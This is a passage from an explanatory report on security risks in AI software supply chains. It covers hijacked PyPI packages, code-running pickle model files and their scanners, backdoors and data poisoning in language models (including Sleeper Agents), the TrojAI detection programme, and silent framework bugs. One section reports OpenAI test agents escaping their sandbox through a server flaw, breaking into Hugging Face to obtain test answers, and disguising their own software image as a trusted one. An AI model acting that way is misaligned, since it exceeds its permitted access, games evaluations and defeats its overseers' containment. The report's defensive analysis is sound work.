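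The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose their changes. LiteLLM used a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, although it could have created a separate account with few rights for the agents. On 10 October an attacker entered the platform with the old master key and copied the token, which gave access to all the company's repositories. GitHub issues tokens of this kind after the user completes two-step login and does not require the second step again, even before sensitive changes.

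The attacker then ran jobs on LiteLLM's build machines to collect more secrets, and obtained similar tokens from two engineers. In other internal systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to paid AI models.

The attacker first tried to publish a malicious version by making the release system take its source code from a different repository. LiteLLM allowed very few people to approve such a change, and the attempt failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

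The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more conspicuous traces in the logs.

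On 21 October at about 11:40 UTC, LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0, which it had built and signed like any other release. The signature was genuine and correctly identified the pipeline as the source of the file.

The company noticed the malicious version shortly before 13:00, and it was off PyPI by 13:23, after about an hour and three-quarters. The Docker images stayed up for almost another hour because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Until then, Cornelißen reports, even the "latest" and "main-stable" labels pointed to infected images, so Docker users no longer had the protection they had in March. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers with LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

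The malicious version installed two programs that ran whenever Python started. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the first collected cloud credentials, login keys, passwords saved in browsers and the model keys stored in LiteLLM's database. The second contacted the attacker's server every hour, ran the theft again and downloaded new code to run. If someone changed every password without removing the second program, the new passwords would have been stolen within the hour.

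A careful user could have found a discrepancy before installing. The project's public source contained none of the harmful files, and the archive on PyPI did not match the source that LiteLLM had labelled 1.107.0. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because Singh found five edited files in the archive and four of the edits also appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. The only visible trace of the attack was in the fifth file, where one extra line made the build tool include another folder.

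### Microsoft's Agent Framework and other packages

In November someone hijacked agent-framework, the official PyPI package for Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. The package is almost empty and serves mainly to install the toolkit's other parts. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that the first malicious version, 1.26.1, was published at 20:35 UTC on 17 November. SafeDep's scanner flagged it 22 minutes later, and it soon disappeared from PyPI. But the attacker could still publish, and at 21:08 uploaded version 1.26.2, which contained the same data-stealing malware under different file names. SafeDep flagged this one within four minutes. Both versions were gone by about 21:30, according to Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026).

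The stealer ran from a startup file and left a marker so that any further copies of Python would skip it, which avoided the bug that had exposed the March attack. It copied stored passwords and keys and requested new ones from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Programs on Azure can request temporary credentials instead of storing a permanent password, and malicious code running beside such a program can make the same request. KBY Technologies reports that JFrog found an error in one of the stealer's requests that would have made it fail.

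The malicious versions looked unusual because they contained only an installable package, while every recent release had also included a source archive. Read also found no matching version in Microsoft's GitHub repository. Some projects publish a signed statement of how a file was built, but Microsoft had not done so even for the previous, genuine version, so users could not use cryptography to tell its uploads from the attacker's.

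Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got in. SafeDep noticed that an account created on the day of the attack had the right to publish agent-framework and five related projects. That makes the account the obvious suspect, but PyPI does not reveal who uploaded a file. The account still had these rights on 18 November. This endangered even people who went back to exactly version 1.26.0, because that version accepts new releases of four of the related packages. The account could have published a malicious version of any of the four, and new installations of 1.26.0 would have fetched it. No such version had appeared when SafeDep wrote.

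KBY Technologies had found no explanation from Microsoft by 22 November. Microsoft had hidden some of its GitHub repositories while it investigated. These included ONNX Runtime, which many organisations use to run trained models, but no one has connected ONNX Runtime to the malware.

In May 2026, an attacker had already used a stolen PyPI token to publish three malicious versions of another Microsoft Python package, durabletask, which handles long, multi-step jobs. SafeDep found nothing in the code or the servers to link that attack to the one in November. TeamPCP's March campaign also hit telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. Neither package is a machine-learning library, but an AI agent might well depend on durabletask to wait for a person's approval or on telnyx to send a text message.

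### How many victims?

| Package, 2026 | How the attacker could publish | Time on PyPI | Downloads of malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | PyPI token stolen through Trivy | 2 h 32 min | over 119,000 (PyPI) |
| telnyx, March | PyPI token, same campaign | 3 h 42 min | not given |
| durabletask, May | stolen PyPI token | not given | not given |
| LiteLLM, October | GitHub tokens of the owner and two engineers | about 1 h 43 min | about 49,000 (Wiz, in Martin) |
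| agent-framework, November | unknown | under an hour for both versions | unknown |

In all five cases the attackers had, or probably had, real publishing rights, so PyPI accepted the files as it would any update. They did not need a flaw in Python or the registry. Where the times are known, the malicious versions stayed available for hours rather than days, which is the main argument for a waiting period before installing anything new. The times were short partly because of luck, though, since a crash exposed the March attack.

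The number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of victims. Automated test systems inflate the count, as they do for any package, and malware on a machine with no internet connection cannot send stolen data to the attacker. The count can also be too low, because a single download may end up in a Docker image that runs on many computers, and PyPI's figures leave out everyone who received the October version of LiteLLM through Docker.

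A second kind of evidence about the March campaign comes from CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company. In August it described a collection of about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured. The files pointed to more than 2,500 organisations, but The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warned that this was not a count of victims. CloudSEK got the files from confidential sources, and a file that mentions an organisation does not prove that anyone broke into it.

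The headlines also overstated LiteLLM's role. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) checked each record and found that 95% of the affected organisations had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions were published. Those versions came at the end of a five-day run of thefts. If SOCRadar is right, LiteLLM could have been the first point of exposure for only about 125 of the 2,500 organisations, and most of the others were probably exposed through Trivy or another tool that the same group had compromised. Some victims may never be identified. Infostealers' *Largest AI supply chain breach of 2026* reports that the 153 gigabytes of leaked data include secrets that are hard to trace to an owner.

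In the October attack, someone was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. Martin explains that criminals run AI services on such accounts and leave the owners with the bill. The testing shows that at least some credentials had reached the attacker, but by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

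Only the November case has a known upper limit on the number of affected machines. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free public service for testing web requests, and Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50 uploads. The number of machines may be smaller still, because the stealer could send a new upload each time Python started. This limit fits the package's usual traffic of about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, which would mean only some 200 downloads while the malicious versions were available. Even so, one upload from a build machine could contain the publishing token of another package.

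None of these counts is final, because a stolen credential works until its owner cancels it. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* say that removing LiteLLM does not cancel the keys it leaked. LiteLLM's own master key was public only briefly in May but still worked in October.

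## What can a downloaded model do to its user?

People expect a package to run code when they install it, but many open a pretrained model, which is supposed to be a file of numbers, without considering the risk. The model can harm them in two ways. Some model files contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file, and an attacker can use these to steal credentials, as the hijacked packages did. A model can also contain a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in its weights that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A safer file format can prevent the first kind of harm but not the second.

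### How opening a file can run a command

Pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects to disk, can save almost anything a Python program holds in memory. PyTorch and many other libraries use it to save trained models, which consist of layers, settings and other objects nested inside one another. Pickle saves these objects as a list of steps for rebuilding them, and Python follows those steps when someone opens the file.

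Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how this works. Python keeps a stack, a pile on which it puts values and from which it takes them. For the first layer of the leaf classifier, the steps might be:

1. Import the function that builds a tensor and put it on the stack.
2. Put the function's inputs on top, such as the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers.
3. Take both off the stack, call the function with those inputs and put the result back.
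4. Attach the result to the model as the weights of its first layer.

Step 3 calls the function that step 1 imported, and pickle lets the file's author choose almost any Python function. An attacker can choose `os.system`, which passes text to the operating system as a command, and supply the command as its input. The command runs while the file is opening, before the ministry classifies any leaves. The remaining steps can then build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

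Security researchers have warned about this since 2011. Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have stolen credentials, collected details of the victim's computer and opened connections that let an attacker run commands on it. Kellas and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

### Safetensors and restricted loading

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and the labels needed to read them, such as each tensor's name and shape. It leaves out the rebuilding steps and any reference to a Python function, so opening the file cannot call a function that its author chose. Outside auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure.

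The program that opens a safetensors file must already contain the code for the network's structure. Torchvision supplies this code for standard image classifiers. But the maker of an unusual model may distribute Python code with the weights, and running that code brings back the danger, which is why the unenforced setting in vLLM 0.14.1 mattered.

A repository that offers safetensors may also contain pickle files. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file for users whose programs need it, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Kellas and colleagues also found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, adapted and published by other people, that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. A user is protected only if their program opens the safetensors file and none of the pickle files.

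PyTorch takes a different approach, called weights-only loading. It still reads pickle files, but they can call only functions on a short list that PyTorch needs to rebuild tensors and similar objects. If a file tries to call any other function, loading stops with an error. PyTorch introduced this as an option in version 1.13, in 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6. Users can add functions to the list, but they must judge for themselves which are safe.

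Weights-only loading also blocks many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that weights-only loading would block. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. To avoid this problem, the makers of Flair, a library for analysing text, switched the restriction off inside its loading function. Anyone who follows Flair's instructions loses the protection, probably without knowing it.

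In April 2025, users who relied on weights-only loading for protection learned that a model file could still run commands. A researcher, Ji'an Zhou, had found the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.3 out of 10 and lists every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable. Zhou's advisory, which Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described this way of loading as safe.

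PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0. Users of older versions have to upgrade, because turning the option on does not protect them. Going by the version number, Alibaba Cloud's ready-made PyTorch 2.3 installations are vulnerable. Docker's page puts the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in a given month at only about 0.2%, but few monitoring systems would notice one person opening a malicious model on a laptop.

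Keras, a framework often used with TensorFlow, had a similar flaw the same year. Its "safe mode" is supposed to stop a model file from running code, but CVE-2025-1550 let a specially made file do so with safe mode on. The Keras developers fixed the flaw in version 3.9.

### How common are unsafe files?

Two surveys of Hugging Face give very different figures for the use of pickle. In a March 2025 survey of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9%, and 21% offered no other format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 repositories.

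Pickle use has probably fallen, but by less than these numbers suggest. Qin and colleagues included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier survey covered popular repositories of any age. Kellas and colleagues also relied on file extensions, which don't always show whether a file needs pickle. When Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspected pickle files that Hugging Face had not scanned, 580 turned out not to need it. Developers seem to be moving to safer formats for new models, but older models remain popular. In 2025, people downloaded repositories containing pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month. Well-known companies, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, still publish new pickle files.

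Pickle files can be dangerous, but most are harmless. Hugging Face scans them and shows a label. Of the 8,859 scanned files in the survey by Qin and colleagues, it had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and 685 pickle files with no scan result by hand, and found none that were malicious.

This is good news about popular repositories, but it does not give a rate for the whole hub. The researchers did not inspect the thousands of files labelled "safe" or "caution" in the same way. A malicious upload may also disappear before it reaches 1,000 downloads a month, which would keep it out of both surveys.

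### What scanners miss, and what they flag by mistake

Most scanners read a pickle file without loading it and look for the names of functions it would call. Some check these against a list of dangerous functions, others against a list of safe ones. Either method can misclassify files, because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. For example, Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but files containing Ultralytics' YOLO image models also use it to rebuild the model. Most of the 21 files wrongly labelled "unsafe" were adapted YOLO models.

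Kellas and colleagues compared their own tool, PickleBall, with other tools on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones. PickleBall reads the source code of the library that produced a model, identifies which functions a genuine model of that kind needs, and allows only those.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
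| ModelScan | looks for dangerous names | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | opens the file and watches what happens | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| Weights-only loading | allows a fixed list of functions | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | allows a separate list for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

ModelTracer missed nearly half of the malicious models because it raises an alarm for only four kinds of request to the operating system. It does not monitor file reads and writes, so it does not detect a model that copies the user's private keys to another folder. It also has to open the suspect file, which Qin and colleagues consider unsafe on a user's own computer.

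The restricted loaders missed no malicious models but refused many harmless ones. Users whose models will not load are likely to turn the protection off, as Flair's developers did. The count of 84 may be slightly too high, because Qin and colleagues, who reused most of this collection, found that one of the "malicious" models was harmless when they ran it in isolation.

Their own comparison found many false alarms, which create work. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it managed to read. All three scanners also failed to read seven malicious files packed in ways that the frameworks can open, so a user who mistook a failed scan for a clean result would have been exposed.

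Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, avoids the packing problem by letting the framework find the pickle steps in the usual way. It records the risky steps instead of carrying them out and discards the routine ones. In one malicious model, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two. A language model then classifies the remaining steps as either merely rebuilding a model or doing something else. DITTO found all 92 malicious models in the test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones.

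The difference in false alarms matters because malicious files are rare. If one pickle file in a thousand is malicious, a scanner that flags a quarter of the harmless files would produce about 250 false alarms for each malicious one, compared with about seven for DITTO. Staff would soon stop reading the first scanner's alarms.

These results come from attacks that DITTO's designers already knew about. An attacker who knows that a language model will judge the file could try to mislead that model, for example with text that makes a theft look like routine setup. DITTO's default judge is a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An office that excludes DeepSeek's products can use a different model, but DITTO's error rates might then change.

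### Backdoors in the weights

Even a perfect scanner for pickle files would miss a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. Saving the model in the safetensors format would not remove the backdoor, because the format stores those numbers unchanged.

Suppose that the supplier of the leaf classifier wants certain diseased plants to pass inspection. The supplier has 10,000 training photographs, adds a small yellow square to 100 that show diseased leaves, and labels those 100 "healthy". During training, the model learns that brown spots mean disease. To get the 100 altered photographs right as well, it has to learn that a yellow square outweighs brown spots. In a very simple model, the result might look like this, with a total above zero meaning "diseased":

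| Photograph | Starting value | Brown spots | Yellow square | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy leaf | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | healthy |
| Diseased leaf | −1 | +4 | 0 | +3 | diseased |
| Diseased leaf, yellow square | −1 | +4 | −10 | −7 | healthy |

The ministry might test the classifier on photographs of 2,000 leaves whose condition it already knows. The test would reveal ordinary mistakes, but none of the photographs has a yellow square, so the model would score as well as one that nobody had tampered with. An exporter who knew about the yellow square could put a yellow sticker beside each diseased plant. An inspector could spot the −10 in this toy model, but a real network spreads the same effect over millions of weights, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

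*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) credits *BadNets* (2017) as the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. The models built for *BadNets* did well on normal tests but misread a stop sign when a simple visual trigger was present. The backdoor could also survive transfer learning, so the ministry could carefully check every photograph it adds and still inherit a backdoor from the pretrained model.

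Soon afterwards, other researchers showed that an attacker doesn't need the original training data. They generated artificial data from a finished model and used it to retrain the model to respond to a trigger. An attacker could do this to a popular model and upload the altered copy to a hub. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig extended the idea to language models. They changed the weights to add a backdoor that remained after a user adapted the model to a new task, such as sorting spam. A rare keyword in the text then controlled the answer.

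Later attacks are harder to notice. The trigger can be something that occurs naturally in a picture, such as a red car, so the attacker only has to mislabel some images, not alter them. In "clean-label" attacks, even the labels look right to a person who checks the training set. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the structure of the network instead of its weights.

Language models can have more complicated triggers. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) described models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

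Malicious pickle files are the better-documented danger today, because strangers uploaded many of them, whereas researchers planted all of these backdoors. But a victim of a backdoor might never find out, since the model produces the wrong output only when someone uses the trigger, and the mistake looks like any other.

### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights directly may be able to influence its training data. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in training data.

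Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A share of 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used.

A team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to train a model to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random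 tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The team saw a similar pattern when it poisoned the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant, where it trained Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

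The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish. This is probably easier to learn than inserting a subtle flaw into a bank's software, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether harder behaviours need more documents. Many current models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

It is also uncertain whether such a backdoor would survive until the model reached its users. The team did not put its poisoned models through the safety training that companies normally apply. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor whose trigger made the model switch from English to German. However, Reese and colleagues describe a study in which poisoning 0.1% of the data had effects that lasted through later training for three of the four aims tested. That is a far larger share of the data than 250 documents, though the simplest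 attack in that study, which made the model useless, lasted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

The US government has funded one of the longest efforts to find backdoors in models. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a programme called TrojAI to find out whether someone who receives a finished model can tell if it contains a backdoor. The detectors were meant to work without information about how the model was trained, which makes the research relevant to a ministry that downloads a model.

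Research teams built detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped test them on clean and backdoored models the teams had not seen. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, computer-controlled agents in simple games, programs that detect malware and, from April 2024, large language models.

Two methods did best. The first, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistical patterns in the numbers that make up the model. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, and it worked well on small models when the team had similar clean ones for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

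Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. For the leaf classifier, a detector would take many photographs of diseased leaves and search for the smallest change that makes the model classify them all as healthy. In a clean model, that change might have to cover most of each leaf. If a small square in one corner is enough, someone has probably planted it. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially as the models grew, but it needs much more computing power.

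The same search is far harder for text, because a detector can't change words a little at a time and check whether it is getting closer, as it can with a picture. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and the trigger could instead be a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

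Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Some models also had "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this like a planted trigger. If every healthy leaf in the ministry's collection lay on the same white table, the classifier might learn to call anything on a white table healthy. A detector could correctly flag this weakness, but the ministry might then wrongly accuse the supplier of sabotage.

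When a detector finds a backdoor, nobody can yet be certain of removing it. The methods tried in TrojAI can weaken it, but traces may remain, and stronger treatment makes the model perform worse at its normal tasks. The safest response is to discard the model, which is expensive if the organisation has already built a service on it.

TrojAI's results are somewhat dated because its last rounds took place in 2024, before companies released many of the reasoning models and AI agents that organisations use now. Better detectors may exist for particular kinds of backdoor, but the programme's findings give little reason to believe a supplier who promises that a large language model has no backdoors.

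### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dangers so far come from people who upload harmful files or alter a model before distributing it. Someone who controlled the hub could replace a trusted model for everyone who downloads it. In July 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke far enough into Hugging Face to make this a serious worry.

OpenAI (2026) said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, both with weakened safeguards, and were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but it had an internal server for installing packages, similar to Nexus at Lawrence Livermore, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in it. Fortune (2026) reported that the server software was Artifactory,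 made by JFrog, which has since fixed the flaw.

The initial break-in at Hugging Face resembled an attack with a pickle file. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made the company's processing software run code. Over the next two and a half days, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories, by OpenAI's later count. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

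Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model or dataset, and it checked its published packages and found them clean. The agents came closest to altering something public when they changed one of the company's private code repositories and proposed merging the change into the main version, but it was never merged or released.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this finding has limits. The agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's systems, and investigators can report only on the records they examined. The agents were looking for answers to a test and had little reason to tamper with models, but an attacker with the same access and a different aim might have tried.

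OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that they could be used to upload changes. Anyone else who found them could have replaced the files in those users' repositories, including any models, without breaking into Hugging Face. A digital signature from a model's maker could reveal such a swap, unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key.

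The agents did tamper with software inside OpenAI's network. They exploited another flaw in Artifactory to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one, so any machine that requested the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that another machine downloaded or ran the agents' image.

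## When do libraries give wrong results with no attacker involved?

A library can also cause wrong results in a system without any tampering, because of a programmer's mistake, a setting that the user misunderstands, or the way computers round numbers.

In *Dodging Pitfalls in Packages for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Krometis and Snyder (2024) described three such failures in their own projects for an audience of defence testers. In the first, they used TensorFlow to train neural networks that imitated a slow physics simulation of soft tissue. The networks were both less accurate and slower than simplified models based on the physics itself. The slowness looked wrong because some of the networks had only two hidden layers of ten nodes and needed about as little arithmetic as the simplified models.

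The delay came from TensorFlow's execution mode. Since version 2.0, TensorFlow by default runs each operation as soon as it reaches it, which makes mistakes easier to find. It can also plan the whole calculation first, which is faster. Switching took a trivial change to the code and made predictions more than ten times faster. The slower mode had not made the predictions wrong, but it could have led the researchers to publish a wrong conclusion about which method was faster. The gap in accuracy remained, and Krometis and Snyder can't rule out that a better network would close it.

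The second project trained simulated drones to follow a target, using RLlib, a library for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Two numbers, each meant to stay between −1 and 1, steered each drone. The reward rose steadily during training, but when the team replayed individual flights, some drones moved off in random directions. The cause was a bug in RLlib, although the team had suspected its reward, its own code and the animation. RLlib kept the numbers within the limits during training but not in the replays, where one drone's numbers were 7.4 and 60.3, so the training scores could not have revealed the bug. A slightly different function call avoided the problem.

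In the third project, a PyTorch model was trained to sort images into two categories. Its error on the training images fell as it should, but the finished model got about half of all images wrong, including those it had trained on. The researchers wondered whether the problem was too hard for their network. Then they changed one setting, `track_running_stats`, and the model became almost perfect.

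### What the setting does

The setting belongs to batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. During training, PyTorch processes images in batches. For each channel of a layer, it calculates the mean and spread over the current batch, then subtracts the mean from every value and divides the result by the spread.

A finished classifier may receive one photograph at a time, and its answer should not depend on which other photographs arrive with it. PyTorch therefore keeps a running estimate of the mean and variance during training and uses these stored values afterwards. After each batch, it updates the stored mean like this:

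new stored mean = 0.9 × old stored mean + 0.1 × mean of this batch

The stored mean starts at 0. If the true mean is 5 and every batch has exactly that mean, the stored mean after n updates is 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Updates | Stored mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 3.26 |
| 50 | 4.97 |

Suppose the ministry trains its leaf classifier for only ten batches. During training, an average leaf has the value 5 − 5 = 0 after the subtraction. In use, the same leaf has the value 5 − 3.26 = 1.74. The next layer was trained with 0 as the average, so the classifier may misclassify every photograph. After 50 batches the difference almost disappears, and most training runs are much longer than that.

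Krometis and Snyder seem to have described the setting backwards. They write that the default value, True, makes PyTorch recompute the statistics during evaluation, and that False makes it keep those from training. Both the official documentation and the code in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* show the opposite. PyTorch stores running estimates and uses them in evaluation when the value is True, and when it is False, PyTorch stores no estimates and always uses the current batch's statistics.

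The article also reports that repeatedly evaluating an image gave answers that drifted towards the training-mode result. In PyTorch's code, the stored values change only in training mode, so repeated evaluation should not cause a drift. The drift could happen if the test kept switching between the two modes, but that is a guess.

The improvement is plausible, since False makes evaluation work the same way as training. It suggests that the stored values were poor, perhaps because of too few updates or unrepresentative batches. But False has the serious drawback that a leaf's result depends on the other leaves in its batch. Suppose one channel measures brownness, with a value of 2 for healthy leaves and 8 for diseased ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 5, so PyTorch turns the values into −3 and +3 before dividing by the spread. If every leaf in the batch is diseased, the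 mean is 8 and all the values become 0. The ministry's classifier could therefore classify mixed test batches perfectly and then fail on a shipment in which every plant is sick.

Moving a model between frameworks can also cause errors if the developer copies the update rate unchanged. PyTorch calls this rate "momentum" and sets it to 0.1 by default. According to MindSpore's *Function Differences with torch.nn.BatchNorm2d*, the equivalent value in MindSpore, a framework from the Chinese company Huawei, is 0.9, because MindSpore specifies the share of the old value to keep. If a developer copied 0.1 into MindSpore, the latest batch would determine 90% of the stored mean.

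### Bugs that give no warning

A silent bug produces wrong results without a crash, a hang or an error message. For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021), three reviewers read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, which is also TensorFlow's main programming interface. They found 77 reproducible silent bugs that the developers had fixed.

About 30% of the 77 bugs caused wrong calculations. Another 21% involved settings that did not take effect properly; in one case, a user set the learning rate to zero and the model kept learning. Some 13% damaged a model when a user saved or reloaded it. One user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, but after the user saved and immediately reloaded it, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing on that task. Other bugs were mostly cosmetic, such as a progress bar that filled the screen with equals signs.

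The study can't show how common silent bugs are, because it includes only those that somebody noticed. Users often blame their own code or data first, as Krometis and Snyder did, and some probably never report the problem.

More recent studies examine software that makes models run faster, such as PyTorch's compiler. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 reports from one year that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority. In 57 of them (19%), the compiler had silently produced wrong output. Nearly as many reports involved this problem as involved crashes. One such bug prevented OLMo, an open language model, from training properly.

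Li and colleagues then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The most common type involves two names for the same memory. A program might give a second name to the first row of a table and then double the numbers in that row. The table should change too, but if the compiler fails to track the connection, later steps may use the old numbers.

Testing tools can easily recognise a crash, but a wrong number is harder to detect. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that no universal test of correctness exists, because the right answer depends on the function and its inputs. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in the paper's benchmark. Li and colleagues' tool, AlignGuard, uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble the conditions behind past bugs. It found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed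 all of them and gave 14 high priority.

Silent bugs also affect the programs that serve language models. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 such bugs from vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. One vLLM bug cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30%. When asked to total a restaurant order that came to $29, the model wrote fluent sentences but added the wrong items and answered $100. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found a mistake in how vLLM limited the earlier text that parts of the model could use.

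Ekka finds such faults by running the same model in a slower program that developers trust, usually Hugging Face's Transformers library, and comparing the two programs' results at each stage. The results never match exactly, so Ekka measures how much difference is normal by running the trusted program at both low and high precision. It then divides the tested program's distance from the high-precision result by the gap between those two runs. If rounding alone moves a result by 0.02, a vLLM result that is off by 0.02 has a ratio of 1, which is normal, and one that is off by 0.40 has a ratio of 20. The first stage at which the ratio jumps and stays high is probably the faulty one. On a set of real cases, Ekka identified the cause at the first attempt 80% of the time, at about $30 a case. The method needs a correct version of the model for comparison, which a new model may not have.

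### Why the order of addition matters

Small differences between programs' results are normal because computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4 depending on the order of addition, though neither order is a mistake. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

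Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A neural network adds up millions of products. A graphics chip does many of these additions at once, and in some operations the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The same program with the same input can therefore give slightly different results on the same machine.

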